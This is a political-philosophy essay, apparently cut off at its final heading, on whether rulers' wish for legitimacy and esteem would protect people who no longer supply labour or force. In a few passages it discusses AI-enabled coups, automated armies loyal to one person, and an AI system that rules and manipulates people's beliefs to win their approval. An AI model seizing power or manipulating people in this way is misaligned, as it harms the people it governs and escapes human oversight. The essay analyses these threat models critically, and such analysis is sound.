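# Whether rulers' desire for legitimacy and esteem would protect people who have no power over them

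## What rulers have needed from their subjects, and what remains if they need nothing

Governments have always depended on the people they govern. Farmers and workers produce what the state taxes, soldiers and police carry out its orders, clerks keep its records, and most people obey without direct supervision. This dependence gives subjects leverage, meaning they can make a ruler worse off by withholding something the ruler wants. They can strike, desert, refuse to pay, riot or, where there are elections, vote for someone else.

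Now suppose that a ruler gets all of this from machines. The economy runs without human labour, and the army and police consist of robots and drones that carry out every order. The people have no vote, a strike would achieve nothing because nobody needs their work, and the machines would put down any revolt. They have become a dependent population, meaning people whose welfare depends on a ruler whom they cannot remove, resist or pressure by refusing to serve. The one remaining restraint on the ruler might be a desire for others to think him admirable or good, or to grant him legitimacy, meaning to believe that he has a right to rule.

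Opinions differ about whether rulers' desire for esteem would protect people who have no power over them. One view is that rulers would still want esteem and would treat people decently to get it. Another is that rulers care only about those who bring them revenue or threaten them. A third is that the love of glory is as likely to harm people as to help them.

Rulers who need nothing from their subjects are still some way off. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots or language models could do about 80% of American job tasks, weighted by working time. It finds that robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks, though mostly in limited settings. Robots compete with human labour on cost in only 0.3% of tasks, and that share would take 40 years to reach 10% if robot prices kept falling at their past rate. The paper's index covers jobs and does not measure whether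 machines could hold a city against its inhabitants.

### Hume's argument, and the step that machines remove

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic statement of rulers' older dependence on their subjects in his 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government*. He asked how so few people manage to govern so many. Force is always on the side of the governed, he observed, because there are more of them, so rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion". He thought this was as true of despotisms as of free governments.

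The argument is roughly that a ruler's power rests on other people's beliefs. His own bodily force reaches only a small way, and other people do everything beyond that for him. They do it because they believe that the government is to the general advantage (Hume's "opinion of interest"), or that the ruler has a right to power and people have a right to their property (his "opinion of right").

Hume argued that even a tyrant who rules by fear depends on other people's opinions. Alone, he would give nobody reason to fear him. People fear him because they expect others to carry out his threats, and those others act on their own opinions. Rewards also depend on opinion, because a ruler must already have authority before large numbers of people will hope for favours from him.

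Hume concedes that an Egyptian sultan or a Roman emperor could ignore what ordinary people wanted and herd them "like brute beasts", since they posed no threat to him, but says that such a despot had to lead his mamelukes (the slave soldiers of Egypt) or his praetorian guard "like men, by their opinion". Ordinary peasants under a despot never had much leverage through force. They had some through their taxes and labour, and beyond that they had to hope that the guards would balk at a massacre or come to prefer another emperor.

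Hume's argument assumes that a ruler needs other people to use force for him, and automated force removes that need. A drone can fire without any opinion about the general advantage or about who has a right to the throne. The ruler can then govern by fear even if nobody supports him, because his subjects need only expect the drone to fire. Hume's sultan could drive his harmless subjects like brute beasts, but he had to lead his guards like men, by their opinion. If machines replaced the guards, he could treat everyone as he treated those subjects.

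The political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969), in *Reflections on Violence*, saw this exception coming. Her main claim was close to Hume's: a government's superiority in weapons lasts only while soldiers and police obey. In the Hungarian Revolution of 1956, she noted, arms passed to the rebels in some cases within hours. When a student revolt shook France in 1968, President de Gaulle went to his generals by night to seek their support, and he got it by making concessions. Even masters who ruled over a larger number of slaves relied on their solidarity with one another. Only robot soldiers, Arendt wrote, could change this, because they might let one man with a pushbutton destroy whomever he pleased. (She also quoted a forecast that such soldiers would make human ones obsolete "within a very few years". That was in 1969, so some caution about dates is in order.)

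Recent writers on AI treat her exception as a practical risk. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator who builds a fully loyal automated army and police force and uses it to suppress uprisings. *AI-enabled coups*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that today's dictators also need civil servants to run the government and a broad workforce to keep the economy producing, and that sufficiently advanced AI could replace all of them, along with the military, with systems loyal to one person.

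The historian Harold James argues in a 2023 column for Project Syndicate that both world wars led governments to extend the vote, because they had to reward soldiers and their families for their sacrifices. He also argues that Europe's aristocrats claimed power because they fought, and lost that claim once they had retired to court life. A short column cannot separate war from the other causes of wider suffrage, but it is plausible that groups gain power when they are needed to fight and lose it when they are not. By the same reasoning, James expects power to move away from the people as machines take over the fighting.

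Roger Berkowitz, in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), points out that somebody has to build, program and maintain a tyrant's drones, so no tyrant is fully independent. He takes little comfort from this, because a programmer or an electrician can justify his job to himself far more easily than a man whose job is to arrest and kill dissenters. The technicians would then be like Hume's mamelukes, a small group whom the ruler must keep content and whose interests need not match the population's. If machines also take over the building and maintenance, even that group loses its power over the ruler.

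*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) makes the bolder claim that AI will leave authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states guide people by threats and by appeals to loyalty, honour and sacrifice, and a machine can at best simulate a response to these. AI that raises output also makes human labour less valuable. The regime ends up with machines it may not control and a growing number of redundant, disaffected citizens.

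The objection's point about disaffected citizens seems weak against the pure case, because disaffection endangers a ruler only when people can act on it, and a reliable automated police force would stop them. Unreliable machines are a more serious problem for the ruler. But a system that stopped obeying him would not necessarily look after his subjects, and if it ruled in his place, it might not care about anyone's opinion. So the objection gives a reason to doubt that rulers will reach the pure case or stay in it for long, but it does not show that the population would have any new protection once they are there.

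### Legitimacy as a means and as an end

Rulers have had two reasons to want legitimacy, and in practice the two are hard to pull apart.

One reason rulers want legitimacy is that it reduces the force needed to make people obey. A farmer who believes that the king has a right to the tax will pay it without a soldier at the door. In *King John's Christmas cards*, the political scientist Rodney Barker (2001) quotes a version of this reasoning from the sociologists Joseph Berger and Morris Zelditch. They write that the supposedly most powerful person in a society depends on the subordinates who actually control the means of force. He can buy their loyalty, but bought loyalty is unstable because subordinates want different things and change their minds. They conclude that every system of domination therefore tries to cultivate a belief in its legitimacy. A ruler who did not depend on subordinates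 would not have this reason to cultivate that belief.

The other reason is that a ruler may want to be in the right, or to have people think so, for its own sake. Barker calls part of this self-legitimation, which is what rulers do to justify their rule to themselves and their circle. This wish can survive full automation because it never depended on anything subjects provided.

The historical evidence is hard to interpret because almost every ruler on record both wanted esteem and needed his subjects' cooperation. A king who waives taxes in a famine may want to be a good king or may want to avoid a riot, and the waiver looks the same either way. So good treatment of people who could strike or rebel is weak evidence of how a ruler would treat people who could not. The informative cases are those where the people at a ruler's mercy could do little to help or threaten him.

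### Praise and praiseworthiness

"Wanting people to think well of you" also covers more than one wish. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Adam Smith distinguished the love of praise from the love of praiseworthiness. The love of praise is the desire for esteem, which is other people's good opinion of a person, including the absence of a bad one. Someone who loves praiseworthiness wants to deserve esteem, even if nobody ever expresses it.

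Smith distinguishes the love of praise from the love of praiseworthiness by how a person takes unearned praise. Someone who applauds us for a thing we did not do "applauds not us, but another person". Such applause may delight a lover of praise, but it gives a lover of praiseworthiness no pleasure. Smith thought the wish for approval alone could have prompted people only to the "affectation of virtue" and the concealment of vice. The wish to deserve approval was needed to make them anxious to be really fit for society.

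Whether a ruler wants to deserve esteem or only to receive it matters a great deal to people who depend on him. A ruler who only wants to receive esteem can get it from a convincing show of kindness, such as a model village where visitors meet well-fed residents. The model village would not satisfy a ruler who wants to deserve esteem, because he would know that people in other villages were going hungry.

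Smith distinguishes the wish to be praised from the wish to deserve praise, but he does not show that the second is common among people with unchecked power. His hopeful guess about people in general is that the wish to deserve praise seems to be stronger in "every well-formed mind", and that only the weakest and most superficial people enjoy praise they know to be false. He qualifies this heavily. He admits that experience shows how common such vanity is, and that men well above the ordinary level have sought praise by very unfair means. Few people, he says, can be content with knowing their own merit unless others acknowledge it too, and someone who habitually does disgraceful things can scarcely feel the disgrace. He also grants that the two wishes often blend, so that a man may not know which of them moved him. About rulers, he repeats the complaint of old officers that flattery at court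 often wins promotion faster than service does, and he counts this as a reproach to the weakness of sovereigns.

He also remarked in passing that pain is a keener sensation than the corresponding pleasure, so undeserved blame can torment a sensible man who would shrug off undeserved applause. If that is right, a ruler might work harder to avoid being called a monster than to be called a benefactor, which could be enough to prevent a massacre but not to make anyone comfortable. He thought, too, that the more we doubt our own judgement, the more other people's matters to us. The two great mathematicians he knew did not mind that the public neglected their work, while the playwright Racine resolved to stop writing for the stage after a cool reception for his *Phèdre*. If so, a ruler with no doubts about himself would not mind what others thought of him.

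### The audiences, and what has to hold

Esteem has to come from somebody. The audience is whoever's opinion the ruler cares about, and there are three candidates.

Subjects are the nearest audience for a ruler who wants esteem, and the only one in which the dependent people themselves can give or withhold it, which leaves them a little leverage. Other rulers and foreigners form another audience. They may have trade or weapons to withhold as well as their good opinion, so a ruler who needs nothing at home may still need something abroad. People also care about the opinion of posterity, though it can neither reward nor punish them. Smith remarks that men have thrown away their lives for a renown they could never enjoy, because they imagined the applause beforehand.

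Rulers also have self-regard, which Smith compared to a court of appeal. Other people, whom he called the "man without", judge first. The "man within", an imagined spectator who is impartial and well informed, can overturn their verdict.

For a wish to be well thought of to protect anyone, four things must hold:

1. **The ruler has the wish**, and has it strongly enough to outweigh whatever kind treatment costs him.
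2. **The audience values kind treatment.** If it admires conquest or monuments more, the ruler will seek its esteem by those routes.
3. **The audience can see the treatment.** Otherwise the model village will do.
4. **The audience is free to withhold its good opinion.** Smith's comparison is with a man who has bribed all the judges. He wins his lawsuit, but the verdict cannot assure him that he was in the right. A ruler who can punish people for failing to cheer does not have to earn the cheering.

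A ruler who loves only praise will protect people only if all four conditions hold. Fewer conditions apply to a ruler who wants to deserve praise, because he already knows how he treats people and cannot gain his own approval through threats. His conduct depends instead on what he thinks deserves praise. If he sincerely believes that conquest does, he can fully approve of himself while leaving his subjects to starve.

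## The view that rulers would still want esteem and act on it

The case for this hopeful view has three steps. Rulers want to feel justified even when no one can punish them. The wish for esteem changes how people act even without laws or payment. And machines would make a ruler so rich that looking after everyone would cost him almost nothing, so even a weak wish for esteem might be enough to make him do it.

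### Whether the wish outlives the need

The German sociologist Max Weber observed that fortunate people are seldom content with just being fortunate. In a passage that Barker quotes, he wrote that the fortunate man "needs to know that he has a right to his good fortune". This remark applies to fortunate people in general, including those who don't need anyone's help. Barker also quotes the political scientist Inis Claude, who thought that power holders have consciences like other people and "cannot comfortably regard themselves as usurpers or tyrants", a discomfort that a robot army would not relieve.

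Barker's evidence is that rulers stage much of their self-justification where their subjects cannot see it. If these displays served only to win obedience, we would expect rulers to show them to the people whose obedience they wanted. Henry III of England spent the equivalent of two years' royal income on Westminster Abbey, which tied his kingship to the saintly Edward the Confessor, though only a tiny part of the population was likely to see it. Ordinary Iraqis entered Saddam Hussein's many palaces only when the regime brought them in to deter American and British air raids. The frieze of the emperor's victories on Trajan's Column in Rome is so hard to see from the ground that archaeologists study it with binoculars. Richard II of England owned a portable devotional painting, the Wilton Diptych, in which, on one art historian's reading, he could see a promise of his welcome in heaven. In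 a 2006 lecture, *Should we take our leaders as seriously as they take themselves?*, Barker adds the Chinese emperors, who went in procession each year along a route hidden from the public to sacrifice at the Temple of Heaven.

So rulers do spend heavily on justifications that their subjects never see. This is weaker evidence than it looks about how a ruler who needs nobody would behave, because the private audience usually included courtiers, officials and guards whom the ruler did need. Barker himself stresses this, arguing that a regime can survive when its subjects stop believing in it but not when its own staff do. He cites several scholars who trace the fall of communist governments in Eastern Europe to a loss of faith among the party elite. The abbey and the procession may have been partly meant for the people Hume said a despot must lead by their opinion, and a ruler with a mechanical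 staff could do without such people. The diptych is better evidence because it served a king praying alone, with no officials there to impress.

Barker infers this "need" from how regularly rulers of every kind behave this way, and he says he is explaining observed behaviour, not predicting it. Still, it would be surprising if the wish vanished as soon as the dependence did, since Weber's remark fits many fortunate people whose fortune nobody threatens.

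It is much more doubtful that self-justification requires any kindness. In another passage that Barker quotes, Weber says that the favoured man wants to see his advantage as "deserved" and the other man's disadvantage as that man's own "fault". A ruler who feels uneasy about hungry subjects can therefore feed them, or he can avoid the expense by deciding that they are hungry because they are lazy or disloyal.

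Barker finds rulers fairly indifferent to what ordinary people think of them. The public may watch some of the ceremonies, he writes, but it has never been the principal audience. One of his examples is the European Commission, the executive of the European Union, in the years before all its members resigned in 1999. On his account, the commissioners readily justified themselves and thought highly of themselves, for reasons that had nothing to do with citizens. One official told a researcher that what mattered was "the image one has about oneself". In the lecture, Barker warns that insulated rulers can become "messianic, careless of the well being and wishes of citizens". His remedy is democracy, with its habits of dissent and distrust, but a dependent population does not have that remedy.

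However, a justification can bind the person who adopts it. Barker quotes the political scientist Joseph Schull, who described Soviet ideology as the language of elites who "constrained each other to obey its conventions". A ruler who tells everyone, himself included, that he is the father of his people would have to account for it if they starved. But Schull's elites had colleagues to hold them to the doctrine, while a sole ruler served by machines would have only himself. The political theorists David Beetham and Christopher Lord replied to arguments like Barker's that subjects today are rarely so powerless that a regime can do without any wider claim to legitimacy. That may well be true, but full automation would make such powerlessness normal.

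### How the wish for esteem can govern conduct

A ruler's desire for esteem protects people only if it changes what he does. The fullest account of how it might do so comes from the economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Philip Pettit. *The Hidden Economy of Esteem* (2000) starts from a puzzle about social norms. If people will not take the trouble to keep the streets clean, it seems that they would not take the trouble to police those who litter either, and that a norm against littering should fail for the same reason.

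Their answer is that this kind of policing can be free. It takes three assumptions:

- People care whether others think well of them, even if the others say nothing.
- People can often tell that someone has seen what they did and formed a view of it.
- How they act affects the esteem they can expect.

A man who drops litter in front of his neighbour immediately loses some of the neighbour's esteem, even if the neighbour does nothing. In an earlier paper, *Hands invisible and intangible*, Brennan and Pettit called this sort of order the "intangible hand", by contrast with the invisible hand of the market. *Corporations in the Economy of Esteem* (2018) also compares it with the "iron hand of the law". The idea is attractive for a dependent population because people who cannot strike, vote or fight can still form an opinion of the ruler, and can hardly avoid doing so.

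Brennan and Pettit argue that esteem is scarce because people judge one another by comparison. A dog-owner who doesn't clean up after the dog attracts a lot of contempt in a town where nearly every other owner does, but little notice in a town where hardly anyone does. As more people seek esteem for something, the usual standard rises and each has to do more to stand out. Rulers who competed to be thought humane could raise the standard for one another in this way. By the same reasoning, a ruler among brutal rulers could gain a reputation for mercy quite easily.

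Brennan and Pettit also argue, in *The Economy of Esteem*, that nobody can buy esteem, which they call an "untradable commodity". An opinion of someone is an involuntary response to how that person seems, so I cannot decide to think well of you because you have paid me. People can trade attention, praise and association, which often lead to esteem, but trading them openly tends to spoil them. Nobody, including the person who paid, believes praise that was obviously bought.

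This seems to me the best point in the case. Machines could supply a ruler with food, soldiers and applause but not, if Brennan and Pettit are right, the sincere good opinion of other people. To earn that, he would still have to do something they admired.

The philosopher Jon Elster objected that people can't successfully pursue esteem, because "nothing is so unimpressive as behaviour designed to impress". Brennan and Pettit reply that people who want esteem mostly act without having it in mind. A productive researcher works from habit and interest and rarely thinks about reputation, but would change course if the admiration stopped. A ruler might likewise be kind out of habit, and the wish for esteem would lead him to correct himself if he slipped.

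They add that people do not much mind vanity in a benefactor. They suggest that Oskar Schindler may have worked so hard to save his Jewish workers from the Nazi death camps because he found it hard to live with their low opinion of him. We would still rank him far above a less vain man who did nothing. If they are right about his motive, the example is close to the case at issue, because the workers' opinion influenced him even though they were at his mercy. But this is only a guess, made in passing to illustrate a point about vanity. A factory owner also sees his workers, while a ruler of millions need never meet his subjects.

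The main weakness is that a ruler can choose whose opinion matters to him. Brennan and Pettit note that people find it hard to think well of themselves when their companions do not, and therefore tend to seek out companions who share their values. An absolute ruler could choose his company more freely than almost anyone, and he might enjoy the sincere admiration of friends who never think about his subjects.

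A ruler could also try to change the standard by which people judge him. People compete for esteem by performing better, but also by seeking publicity and by what Brennan and Pettit call framing, as when academics with weak research records argue for the importance of teaching. Publicity and framing don't necessarily benefit a ruler's subjects. The conduct that wins esteem may also be harmful in itself, and Brennan and Pettit give the norm of revenge as an example. So a wish for esteem would plausibly influence a ruler's conduct, but not always for the better.

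### How cheap kindness might become

Even a weak wish in the right direction might be enough if kindness cost next to nothing. The blogger Scott Alexander has put this argument most plainly. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he made fun of a fear among well-off people in Silicon Valley that anyone who fails to get rich before machines replace labour will sink into a "permanent underclass". He thought it unlikely that a few oligarchs would end up owning everything, and he thought that people would be fine even then. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so "your worst-case scenario is owning a terraformed moon in one of his galaxies". (The post also appeals to how future historians will judge the present generation.)

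Readers had strong opinions about the moon. Alexander gave a more sober version early in 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*. The arithmetic is simple. Suppose the economy grows by a factor of *g* and the population stays the same. Keeping everyone at today's standard of living then takes as much as the whole economy produces today, which is a share of 1/*g* of the new total:

- After 100-fold growth, which Alexander compares to the Industrial Revolution, the share is 1%.
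- After million-fold growth, which he associates with settling the solar system, it is 0.0001%.

For comparison, he says that charity now redistributes about 2% of income in the United States and government redistributes 25%. He expects the future target to be met, partly because many people who are getting rich from AI have said they are interested in giving.

Warren Buffett made a similar observation about his own fortune in *My Philanthropic Pledge* (2010), where he promised more than 99% of it to philanthropy and said that he and his family would "give up nothing we need or want." If someone that rich can give away 99% without losing anything he needs or wants, giving away 1% should not require exceptional virtue.

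The calculation leaves out the possibility that the things people live on, such as land, may not become plentiful as fast as everything else. If machines could make more valuable use of a field, a ruler who let people farm it would give up whatever the machines would have produced there. The calculation also leaves out that a larger population would need a larger share. The comparison is rough as well, because Alexander's targets are shares of wealth, while his figures for present redistribution are shares of income.

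He accepts that workers in the industries AI affects first may have a very bad time before the growth arrives. He also regards coups by AI company executives, and rule by a tiny number of people, as serious concerns, though he thinks they have more to do with freedom and democracy than with poverty. This is a large concession on the question of protection, because a ruler who spends 1% on his subjects' food may still imprison them, and cheap food does not protect people from a ruler who enjoys dominating them.

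The 25% does not belong in the comparison, because it shows what people with votes can obtain. American governments collect that money by law, and they answer to voters, many of whom receive some of it. People without votes could not count on any of it.

That leaves the 2% that Americans give through charity, which is still twice the 1% target. But that figure covers a whole society, and much of the money comes from people of ordinary means. Buffett's letter says they go without films and dinners to support their churches and schools, and he thought many of them sacrificed more than he did.

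Kindness that requires little sacrifice may also earn rulers little esteem. According to *Corporations in the Economy of Esteem*, people earn esteem through a sincere disposition to make sacrifices for others, and acts meant to improve one's reputation count for little. Giving up a millionth of one's wealth is too small a loss to count as a sacrifice. And if every ruler did it, none would stand out.

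A weaker version of the argument could still hold. If Smith is right that blame hurts more than praise pleases, a ruler who would get no credit for giving up a millionth of their resources to feed people might still do it to avoid being blamed for letting them starve.

### What very rich donors have promised and given

Billionaires are probably the nearest thing to a test of this view, because they have far more than they can use and no one can make them give most of it away. According to Forbes figures reported in Ekonomim's *Milyarderlerin serveti büyüdü, bağış oranı düştü* (2026), the 400 richest Americans have given at least $366 billion over their lifetimes. That is 4.4% of their wealth, down from 4.6% in 2025 and 5% in 2024. More than 40% of them have given less than 1%, and about 45 have given nothing or almost nothing. Forbes leaves out money still in donors' foundations and probably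 misses some private gifts.

These figures are better for Alexander than they first appear, because the average is more than four times his 1%. The falling share is not a problem in itself, since the share he requires also falls as wealth grows. A yearly comparison gives a similar result. The total given rose by $47 billion while the list's wealth rose by $1.4 trillion, so new giving was about 3% of the gain.

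The average of 400 people can mislead here, because a dependent population has only one ruler. If he gave like someone picked at random from the list, there would be a more than 40% chance that he would give less than 1%. The target is much easier to meet in the million-fold case, where it is $10,000 for a fortune of $10 billion. Presumably nearly everyone on the list has given that much to some cause. But these donors chose their own causes, and Alexander's calculation works only if the money reaches everybody.

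Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates launched the Giving Pledge in 2010. Signers promise to give away at least half their wealth, during their lives or at death. *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), a report by the Institute for Policy Studies, examines how well they have kept that promise. The institute campaigns for wealth taxes, but it explains its method and publishes its data. For each signer, it divides total gifts by the sum of those gifts and remaining wealth, counting a couple or family as one signer.

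Of the 57 American signers from 2010, only one living couple, John and Laura Arnold, had given away half their wealth. Eight of the 22 American signers who had died had given half, though some estates were still unsettled. The wealth of the 32 original signers who were still billionaires had grown 283% since 2010, or 166% after inflation. The original group had given an estimated $206 billion, about 80% of it to private foundations, which can hold money for years before passing it on.

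Lake (2026) reports in *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge* that a spokesperson for the Pledge called the report "misleading" for excluding gifts to foundations. That criticism is hard to reconcile with the institute's decision to count the Arnolds' gifts, which went mostly to their own foundation. A better defence is that the living signers have not broken any promise yet, since they may give at death. The signers who have died are a fairer test, and only eight of those 22 kept the pledge.

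Some people have still given enormous amounts. George Soros never signed, but Lake cites a Forbes estimate that he has given away 76% of his fortune. Buffett, who died in December 2026, had given more than $76 billion in shares, according to The Standard's *How Warren Buffett made philanthropy the billionaire endgame* (2026), and had set a 2034 deadline for distributing the rest. Jeff Bezos has given a much smaller share. John (2026), in *Jeff Bezos gave away $629 million in Amazon stock in 2026*, puts that gift at less than 0.3% of his stake. Bezos also promised $10 billion through his Earth Fund, which has spent about a quarter of it with four years to go.

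The very rich seem to be changing their minds about whether such giving is admirable. In its first two years, 96 people signed the Pledge, compared with four in 2024, 14 in 2025 and four in 2026 as of December (CNN count, cited in Asharq Al-Awsat, *لماذا تخلى مليارديرات «تعهُّد العطاء» عن خطة لوارن بافيت للتبرع بمعظم ثرواتهم؟*, 2026). The investor Peter Thiel has been urging signers to withdraw and says that most of those he has spoken to regret signing (Angelo, *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon the Giving Pledge*, 2026).

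Others have publicly changed course. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, disappeared from the list in 2024 and now says that much charity does harm. Larry Ellison of Oracle said he was amending his pledge to fund his own research institute, built around for-profit companies.

Signatures don't measure actual giving, and Angelo also cites a count in which giving by the wealthiest Americans rose by 35% in 2025, though it remained well below its 2021 peak. But Brennan and Pettit's theory gives reason to worry about the change of mood. The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie wrote in 1889 that a man who dies rich "dies disgraced", and he gave away most of his fortune. Among people who think giving is foolish, keeping the money brings no disgrace. If a ruler's kindness depended on the opinion of his peers, they could change their minds and his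 subjects would have no say.

The founders of AI companies matter most here, because Alexander's optimism is partly about them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed the Giving Pledge in 2024 and said he wanted to support "technology that helps create abundance for people" (Pollard 2024, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman pledges to donate most of his wealth*). Amodei has not signed, but he and the six other founders of Anthropic have promised to give away 80% of their shares in the company. That promise was worth $112 billion at the price of the company's stock market debut in November 2026, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

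It is too early to say what the founders' promises to give will lead to. The listing documents describe the promises as voluntary and revocable, and the founders have not decided when or to whom they will give, according to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*. The arrangement also shows that a donor can give generously and lose little control. The founders together decide how to cast 50.1% of shareholder votes, and each could give away up to 98% of his or her original shares and still take part in that decision.

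Anthropic is also putting 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. *From Carnegie to Claude*, in The New Indian Express, reports that Anthropic will own the fund as a company, so the fund will not have to make the minimum yearly payments or file the public tax returns that the law requires of a foundation. The gifts are no less valuable to the people who receive them, but this arrangement gives those people money without leverage, and a population that depended on a kind ruler would be in the same position.

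Billionaires are an imperfect stand-in for rulers. According to the Institute for Policy Studies, they get good press, influence over charities and tax savings of up to 74 cents on the dollar from giving. A self-sufficient ruler would not need these benefits, and so would have fewer reasons to give. But billionaires also live in countries where the government already supports the poor, so people seldom starve because a billionaire did not give. A ruler who knew that nobody else would feed his subjects might feel more responsible for them. I do not see how to tell from the donors' behaviour which difference matters more.

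### If the ruler is an AI system

Everything so far relies on human psychology. Smith, whom Brennan and Pettit quote, thought that nature had given people "an original desire to please". An AI system that ruled in its own right would not inherit this desire and would have to acquire it through design or training. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, reports the argument that nobody should expect such a system's goals to include respect for human flourishing unless researchers solve some open technical problems. He also mentions ways this might be wrong. Developers might have enough control, even if imperfect, to ensure a minimal respect for people. Training might leave the system with firm rules against harming them. Or a system clever enough to seize power might also be able to reflect on its reasons and come to care. None of these routes involves esteem, and a system that cared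 about people would look after them whether or not they admired it. A system might instead come to want human approval for its own sake, perhaps because its developers had rewarded it for answers that people liked. Like a vain human ruler, it could then either earn people's good opinion or manipulate them into holding it. Bales notes that AI systems might exercise power by shaping what people believe and want, and a system that could do that would have little need to earn their approval.

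## The view that rulers care only for people they need

Sceptics reply that most decent government has a simpler explanation than a wish for esteem. Rulers look after people who are useful or dangerous to them, and everyone else gets what is left over. Drago and Laine put this bluntly in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a set of essays on what would happen to ordinary people if AI could do all their jobs. Powerful actors, by which they mean states, companies and other large organisations, "don't care about you out of the goodness of their heart". They care for two reasons:

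- People bring in money, usually as taxes or profits.
- People affect whether the powerful keep their power, by voting or by threatening revolt.

A dependent population does neither. If Drago and Laine are right, it could hope at best for charity, and nobody should count on that.

### How usefulness protects people

A state that lives on taxes collects more when its citizens earn more. It therefore has a reason to build schools and roads, run reliable courts and keep people out of destitution, and citizens who know that the state needs them can bargain for more. Drago and Laine see the same thing in companies. Technology firms in Silicon Valley have given programmers free meals and done their laundry, because a programmer who felt neglected could leave for a competitor. (A footnote adds that this was true at least until AI got better at programming.)

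Drago and Laine compare an automated economy to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so needs little tax or work from its people. Countries rich in natural resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the "resource curse". A government funded by oil gains little from educating anyone beyond the few people who extract and ship it. The "intelligence curse" is the same loss of incentive, with AI in place of oil. Drago and Laine expect it to be worse, because AI does not run out and because oil states still need people to fight, administer and drill. They argue that the state would lose this incentive even if some jobs, such as teaching, always went to humans. Parents may well go on wanting human teachers, they say, but the state would still have no reason to pay for the school.

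Drago and Laine's examples vary in quality. They cite the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals and where 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But untapped minerals provide no income, and the country has been through years of war. Norway is more informative. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, and its people live very well. Drago and Laine attribute this to the stable democracy and competent bureaucracy that Norway had before it found oil. Norwegians could still vote when the state came to need their taxes less, so they kept some leverage.

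Being useful protects people only if it gives them leverage, and many useful people in history have had none. Slave owners, for example, needed their slaves' work and got it by force.

Elsewhere in *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine grant that cultures and institutions have a lot of inertia, and they call the pull of incentives strong but "not absolute". This view, that kindness tends to wear away when rulers gain nothing by it, is much easier to defend than the claim that the powerful never care about anyone useless to them. A single kind king would refute only the second claim.

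### Whom a ruler has to keep happy

The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith offer a reason why this protection would wear away, which is that rulers who spend money on the wrong people lose their jobs. They explained the idea to a general audience in a 2011 Carnegie Council talk, *The Dictator's Handbook*. Every leader depends on a winning coalition, the people whose support he needs to stay in office. Smith put an American president's coalition at about 35 million voters. He said people had argued over whether North Korea's was seven or eight men.

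The size of the coalition determines the cheapest way to keep it loyal. If a ruler has $1 billion to spend on staying in office, ten generals could get $100 million each, which a rival would struggle to match, but 35 million voters would get only about $29 each and would probably prefer hospitals or clean water that they can all use. So leaders with large coalitions provide public goods, while leaders with small ones pay their supporters. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, state the general rule that the larger the winning coalition, the more weight leaders put on effective public policy. People outside the coalition may also benefit from the hospitals, but on this theory that is a side effect.

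A ruler also gains by choosing his coalition from a large pool, because supporters who know he can easily replace them will accept less.

In the talk, Smith's last piece of advice to would-be dictators was never to be nice to the people at the coalition's expense. Robert Mugabe ruined Zimbabwe's economy, he said, but always paid his senior officers. Julius Caesar tried to lighten the people's debts, and his friends, to whom they owed the money, killed him. Historians give other reasons for the killing as well. Than Shwe, the general who ruled Burma, gave his people no such help. When survivors of Cyclone Nargis took shelter in monasteries and schools, he had the army drive them back into the flooded areas, because people who had gathered in one place might organise against him.

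On this account, a ruler who wants the poor to love him can spend on them only what is left after he has paid the people who could remove him. One of Smith's rules is that rulers should tax heavily, but not so heavily that people stop working, "because you do need them to keep working". He allowed an exception for a ruler with money from outside, such as foreign aid. If machines did all the work, rulers would permanently fall under this exception.

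Robots would also put a ruler outside the theory's scope, because the theory explains what rulers do by what they must do to stay in office. A ruler whom robots keep in office needs no coalition and can spend his money as he likes without endangering himself. Caesar with a robot guard could have cancelled every debt in Rome. Than Shwe with a robot army would not have needed to fear a crowd in a monastery. Automation would remove a ruler's usual reasons for treating people well, along with some of his usual reasons for treating them badly. His conduct would then depend on what he wanted, which a theory of political survival does little to explain.

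### Neglect without a selfish ruler

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone in power is selfish. People influence the systems they live under through open means, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and also because those systems cannot run without their work. If AI gradually takes over this work, each replacement may seem sensible to the official or company making it, but the state may still end up with little reason to serve its people. The paper also treats rentier states as a precedent.

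Competition between states could have the same effect. *The Intelligence Curse* reports a model by MacInnes and colleagues in which a state can keep only the social arrangements that let it compete with rivals. In one of their examples, bronze was so scarce that only a small elite in chariots could have bronze weapons, and that elite dominated both the battlefield and the rest of society. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large infantry armies, and power and wealth then spread more widely. Weapons that need no soldiers might reverse this, as Harold James expects.

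This is a problem for Alexander's argument that kindness will become very cheap. One per cent of the economy may not seem small to a ruler who thinks his rival is spending everything on weapons. A ruler without serious rivals would not have this excuse.

Over a longer period, people may also stop admiring rulers who look after the population. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a sympathetic critique, highlights the point that cultures have so far had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, and that this limit would disappear once AI made human labour obsolete. Drago and Laine cite the historian Ian Morris, who argues that farming favoured hierarchical values and that industry then favoured freer ones. If he is right, the admiration people now feel for a ruler who builds schools may depend partly on the usefulness of educated people. The population could first stop being useful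 to the ruler, and some generations later people could stop believing that neglecting it is shameful. This is speculative, and the critique finds such scenarios much less worrying than AI systems that seek power. It also holds that they still depend on AI being misaligned, which roughly means having aims that people did not intend.

### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

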